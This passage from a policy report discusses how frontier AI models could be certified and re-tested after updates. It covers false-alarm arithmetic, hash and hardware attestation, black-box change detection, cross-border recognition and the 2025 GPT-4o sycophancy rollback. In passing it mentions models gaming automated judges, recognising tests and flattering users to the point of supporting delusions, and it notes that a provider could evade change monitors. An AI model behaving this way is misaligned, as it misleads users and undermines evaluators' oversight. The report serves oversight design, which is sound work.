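The stroke software has one purpose and a fixed measure of success. General-purpose systems usually have neither, and CERRE notes that they also lack an initial conformity assessment to compare later versions against. A developer may retrain a frontier model to improve dozens of skills at once, using data it had not yet collected when the regulator reviewed the plan. A short list of specific modifications would cover very little of such retraining.

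Fibresolve's plan only had to guard against a fall in performance, because a better diagnosis is always welcome. But a frontier model that gets better at hacking may be both more useful and more dangerous, so its plan would need upper limits on dangerous capabilities as well as a minimum refusal rate for harmful requests.

Partial re-testing depends on tracing what a change affects. Engineers can often do this for a firewall by checking which parts of the program use the altered code. But training a model to write insecure code has changed its answers about unrelated subjects, so a developer can't safely skip a test just because the training data had nothing to do with it.

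Deciding what to re-test is easier when the developer changes something other than the weights. CERRE distinguishes changes to the model, the system around it, its safeguards, and the people and procedures responsible for it. The table shows how partial re-testing would apply to an example of each.

| What changes | Example | Earlier results that could stand | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
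| Model | Fine-tuning for shorter answers | None without a check | A broad sample of behaviour, including unrelated subjects |
| System | Access to a web browser | Tests of the model without tools | Tasks that the browser makes possible, and refusals while using it |
| Safeguards | A new filter for dangerous answers | Tests of the model without the filter | Attempts to get past the filter, and harmless answers it blocks |
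| Organisation | A different team monitors misuse | Tests of the model and its filters | The new team's procedures |

Medical regulators have little experience with generative models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a 2026 FDA discussion paper which suggests that manufacturers could rerun benchmarks on a modified device.

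The discussion paper leaves open what evidence a change needs if the manufacturer used an AI judge to select it. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a medical chatbot and releases the one that an automated judge scores highest. That version may give the best advice, or it may only have learned to give answers that the judge scores highly. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any such change under a plan. Frontier developers and evaluators also use automated judges, so they would need a similar check.

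### What a plan for a frontier model could specify

A plan could specify what happens after each change without specifying the changes themselves. The developer and the regulator would agree on the same core tests for every update. These could cover dangerous capabilities, refusals, deception and signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. The evaluator should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, because a developer that knew them all could train its model to pass, even unintentionally.

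The plan would also set limits that trigger a full evaluation. For example, if the certified version completed 40 of 100 simulated intrusions, the developer might have to delay release and order a full evaluation of any update that completed 50 or more.

Limits on many measures would produce false alarms. Suppose the core set has 20 independent measures, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its limit when nothing has really changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

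1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Almost two-thirds of harmless updates would therefore need a full evaluation. If the plan reduced the chance of a false alarm on each measure to 0.25 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 5 per cent. But the evaluator would then need roughly twice as many trials to have the same chance of detecting a real change of a given size. A regulator could reasonably accept more false alarms for hacking or biological weapons than for rudeness.

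The approval should also have an expiry date, because an evaluation can become outdated even if the model stays the same. An evaluator with a better test harness may find abilities that an earlier evaluator missed, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. Six months would match how often the EU's Code of Practice normally requires updated risk reports for the most capable models. The three years that UN Regulation 156 allows for a carmaker's update system would be far too long.

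The three medical regulators also want manufacturers to be able to reverse a failed change. A developer that runs the model only on its own servers can restore the certified version, but one that releases the weights can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Models with downloadable weights would therefore need more thorough core tests, since an error found after release would be permanent in those copies.

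### A permitted update that harms another system

Neither route works well for CERRE's hospital example, in which a planned update to a system that scores patients' risk before surgery could make the alarms on the ward less reliable. The example has four systems from different vendors. The first produces the risk scores. The second uses them to advise on the dose of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with high-risk patients. The third sounds the ward alarm sooner for high-risk patients, and the fourth uses the third system's predictions to help allocate beds and decide who can go home.

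Suppose the first system used to put an elderly patient's risk of serious complications at 12 per cent, and the update correctly lowers this to 8 per cent. If the ward system uses sensitive alarms only above 10 per cent, it now takes longer to alert a nurse. Its maker may have chosen 10 per cent because that worked well with the old, inflated scores. If the ward system then misses early signs of trouble, the fourth system could also suggest sending the patient home too soon.

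Approval in advance would not prevent this if the plan required testing only the accuracy of the risk scores, which improved. Partial re-testing could miss it too. The first vendor would re-test its scores for elderly patients and find them better, while the ward system's vendor would have no reason to test a product it had not changed.

UN Regulation 156 comes closest to dealing with the problem. It requires carmakers to identify how an updated system interacts with others in the vehicle, which they can do because they are responsible for the whole car. In the hospital, no single vendor knows how all four systems interact.

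A better plan would therefore limit how much the scores may change, even when the change makes them more accurate. The vendor might have to warn customers if more than 2 per cent of patients would move between risk groups. Before installing the update, the hospital could then run both versions on past patients' data and ask the ward system's vendor to adjust the alarms. CERRE considers the AI Act's rules on supplier agreements and on monitoring after sale relevant here, but does not settle how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital.

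A frontier developer has the same problem with many more customers, and CERRE doubts that a provider could monitor everything its customers build. An update could pass every core test and still disrupt a program that relied on the old model's behavior. The developer could at least announce each update in advance and keep the old version available while customers test their own systems.

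## If a model changes after other countries have accepted its certificate, who must re-test it?

The country that issued the certificate is usually best placed to re-test a changed model, provided the other countries are told of the change and can suspend the model within their own borders. Vehicle approvals work roughly this way. Frontier models have no such arrangement, and a foreign authority often can't tell whether the model its citizens use is still the certified version.

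### Checking a file

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, so anyone who has downloaded a model can compute its hash and compare it with the one on the certificate. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how a signed hash lets users confirm that they have the model its creators intended. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that signs models of any format and size. An assessor could use this tool to sign the exact version it tested.

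A different hash proves that something changed but not how much. Harmless compression and training on malicious data would both produce an unrelated hash. A hash also doesn't help when the model runs only on the developer's servers, because a foreign authority never sees the file. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that signing protects stored files but not a service's outputs.

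### Checking a model on someone else's computer

Secure hardware can partly solve this problem. A trusted execution environment is an isolated, encrypted part of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot normally read or alter. For hardware attestation, the chip can sign a record of the software running in this environment, and someone in another country can check that record.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses hardware attestation to link a test result to a particular model. The assessor loads its encrypted test questions and the developer loads its encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model, the questions and the test software. When someone later uses the model, the hardware checks that the weights match the tested ones and signs a record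 linking the model's answer to the test result. A foreign authority could then know which version the assessor tested and which version its citizens are using.

The prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters at 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable graphics chips could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal cost, but the technology they describe could not run a model across several such chips, which the largest models require. *KNOX* (2026) describes a newer system that uses a secure graphics chip. The system hashes the weights once per run, and the input and output of every call.

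Everyone must still trust the hardware. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted the secret keys used for attestation by placing a device between a computer's processor and its memory. An attacker with those keys could run AI software without the protections. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but the developer or its cloud provider has it, and those are the companies a foreign authority would want to check.

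Attestation also identifies software without showing that it is safe, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses.

### When the weights stay the same

A model can behave differently even if its weights haven't changed. In 2025, users of the social network X received versions of the chatbot Grok with altered system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three such incidents in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A hash of the weights alone would not have revealed these changes.

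Faulty serving software can have a similar effect. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to one model.

A certificate should therefore list separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and serving software. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how secure hardware can prove that a known filter ran on a particular answer without revealing the AI agent behind it. *AEX* (2026) proposes a simpler method, signed records of requests and answers, but says these cannot prove which weights a service used or rule out hidden prompts.

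### Testing from outside

An authority can also check for changes by using the service as a customer would. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services with answers from the Llama weights that Meta had released, and found that 11 services gave a different distribution of answers. If a model's weights are secret, the original assessor could record answers during its evaluation and share them with other countries for comparison.

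This method can miss changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it rarely detected that a provider had compressed a smaller model, and it could give false alarms when honest providers used different software. It also struggled when a provider replaced the model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for such partial replacement, but the auditor needs full access to a reference copy of the model.

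Newer methods are much more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues sent AI services only the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the most likely next tokens. Averaging these over repeated requests can reveal a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though LoRA, a less resource-intensive kind, was harder to detect. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach supplied the probabilities.

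They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. They asked some of the providers what had happened. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details.

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's answers. It searches for short prompts on which two possible first words are almost tied. With randomness set to its minimum, a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same word.

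Suppose an unchanged model picks each of two words half the time. The chance that three attempts all give the same word is 2 × (1/2)^3 = 1/4. If an authority uses five such prompts, the chance that all five wrongly suggest a change is:

(1/4)^5 ≈ 0.001

Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so the authority should look for changes that last. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 services daily for 23 days, counting only changes that lasted at least four days, and found eight. One provider's public log confirmed that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

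These tests can't tell whether a model has been retrained or is just running on new hardware, so an alarm would justify questioning the developer but would be a poor reason to suspend a certificate. A provider that recognised the test prompts could also avoid an alarm by answering them with the old model.

### One change under three definitions

Suppose country A has assessed a frontier model, and countries B and C have accepted the certificate. Each country defines a significant change differently. A counts changes that materially alter the model's risks, much as the EU's Code of Practice does. B counts any change to the weights or safeguards. C counts only changes that use more than a third of the original training compute, as the EU's rule does for firms that modify someone else's model.

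The table shows whether the old certificate would still cover the changed model.

| Change | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer compresses the model to serve it more cheaply | Yes, if its behaviour stays much the same | No | Yes |
| The developer adds safety training | Yes, unless it materially alters the risks | No | Yes |
| The developer uses reinforcement learning with new tools | Probably not | No | Depends on the compute |
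| A firm in B fine-tunes the released weights | Depends on the effect | No | Almost certainly |

Each of the four changes could leave the certificate valid in one country and void in another. If the agreement left each country's definition in force, the developer would have to follow B's definition, the strictest, to keep selling everywhere, so B would in effect set the rule for all three countries.

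The UN's vehicle agreement lets the country that issued an approval decide for all the others. Under the United Nations (2016) text, a manufacturer must tell that country "without delay" if the recorded details of an approved product change. No other country can amend the approval. The text took effect in September 2017, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement*.

The issuing authority then chooses among three procedures:

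- a revision, which updates the documents when the change is unlikely to harm safety or the environment much and the product still meets the rules
- an extension, which it uses when the change requires further tests, among other cases
- a new approval, when amending the old one is not enough

The authority uses a standard form to tell the other countries its decision, and each extension adds one to a counter in the approval number. A model's certificate could use a similar number, so that officials in C could see the latest version that A had examined.

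The other countries still have the right to ban a faulty product within their own borders. If nobody corrects the fault within three months, the issuing country must withdraw the approval. This deadline can be extended to up to six months if no other country objects.

The vehicle agreement is a precedent for the duty to report changes, the three procedures, the national ban and the deadline for withdrawal. No government has tried applying these rules to AI models, so extending them to AI is reasoning by analogy.

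### Who would re-test after each change

Often only the company running a model can tell that it has been quantised, the form of compression described earlier. The agreement should require the developer to report quantisation to A, and A to tell B and C. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, which uses secure hardware, could help because it can prove that a compressed model came from the certified one, though not that the two behave alike. In their tests, the compressed Llama answered 51.4 per cent of general knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed version 58.9 per cent, but the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

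A should therefore run a short equivalence test on the compressed model. Saving money isn't urgent, so the developer can keep serving the certified version until A has finished. The certificate stays valid for that version.

New safety training can be much more urgent. If attackers have found a way past the model's safeguards, people in all three countries are at risk while the certified version stays in use. The developer could release the repaired version at once if it notified all three authorities the same day, and the certificate could cover that version provisionally for, say, 30 days. A would use that time to re-test refusals and unrelated behaviour, because the earlier experiments showed that a safety patch can make some models less safe.

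The vehicle agreement offers a loose precedent for provisional cover. When a new technology does not fit the existing rules, a country may approve it provisionally for its own territory, and other countries may choose whether to accept that approval. B and C could likewise choose whether to accept provisional cover for a repaired model.

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and training it this way with new tools could give it abilities nobody has tested. The developer should tell A before release, and A should run a full evaluation and issue a new certificate. B and C could run their own tests for threats to critical infrastructure. Until A issues the new certificate, only the old version would be certified. If a dangerous capability were found only after release, each country should be able to suspend the new version immediately.

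When a firm in B fine-tunes the released weights, the original developer may never find out, and A may have no authority over the firm. The original certificate still covers the original weights, but the firm can't use it for its own version, and comparing the hashes would show if it tried. B should apply the shared definition, decide what tests the firm needs and issue any new certificate, which A and C could then accept. The vehicle rules similarly require a separate application for each new type of product.

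Country B might have no evaluators and need to hire Country A's. It also could not test every fine-tuned model, so it might start with those that have dangerous capabilities or many users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, even though the update had passed the company's usual checks. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had become excessively flattering and even supported users' delusions and destructive ideas.

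According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

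OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, which is behaviour that is too eager to please, and it decided to release the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

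If A had certified GPT-4o, a rule that sorts changes by their expected size would probably have put this update in the lowest category. OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Even if A had repeated its original tests, the model would have passed unless those tests covered sycophancy. Re-testing in B and C would have helped only if their evaluators had looked for something that OpenAI and A had not.

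People in all three countries would have received the faulty version at almost the same time. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A three-month deadline for correcting a fault would have been useless, because the episode lasted less than a week. A check of the weights would also have missed the Sunday repair, which changed only the system prompt.

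Quickly sharing complaints among the three authorities would have been more useful, as would giving advance notice and keeping the old version, both suggested in the previous section. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion. It wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce subtle updates and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

### Three ways to divide the work

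Before this episode, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. The table compares the working days needed to evaluate five updates under three arrangements, assuming 20 days per evaluation, in line with the AEF-1 standard. Under the shared rule, A tests all five updates, and B and C also test the one with the largest effect.

| | Original assessor decides for all | Each state decides for itself | Shared rule sorts changes by size |
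|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations a year | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| Working days of testing | 100 | 300 | 140 |
| Delay before release everywhere | One evaluation | The slowest of three | One evaluation, or the slowest of three for the largest change |
| Chance of a split certificate | Low | High | Low for most changes |
| Main weakness | One missed fault affects every country | Duplicated work and conflicting decisions | Someone may understate the size of a change |

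The 140 days are probably an overestimate, because a small change would need only a short re-test.

Split certificates could be common if each state decided for itself, even with identical definitions and tests. Suppose each country has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a harmless update. The chance that the three disagree is:

1 − 0.95^3 − 0.05^3 ≈ 0.14

Over five harmless updates, the chance of at least one split decision is about 54 per cent. After a split decision, the developer would have to run different versions in different countries or withhold the update from all of them. A product that another company had built on the model might be legal at home but illegal abroad, even though nobody had found a real fault.

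Separate tests do, however, make it much less likely that a dangerous capability will be missed. With the 20 per cent miss rate from the earlier example, three independent evaluators would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. The extra tests are therefore worth running after reinforcement learning with new tools, but hardly worth running after compression.

This favours the shared rule, with one adjustment. A should classify each change by its measured effect on the core tests proposed in the previous section, rather than by the compute used or the developer's description. B and C could have 14 days to challenge the classification, the same period the vehicle agreement allows for comments when authorities interpret a rule differently. Urgent safety repairs would not have to wait for those 14 days to pass.

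B and C would also keep the right to suspend the model at home. The certificate could then be valid in A but not in B for a time, but that is better than forcing B to keep a model it has good reason to think dangerous. B should have to send its evidence to the others within a day or so, and A should have perhaps two weeks to correct the fault, withdraw the certificate or explain its disagreement. If A and B still disagreed, a joint panel could commission a test from an evaluator in a fourth country.
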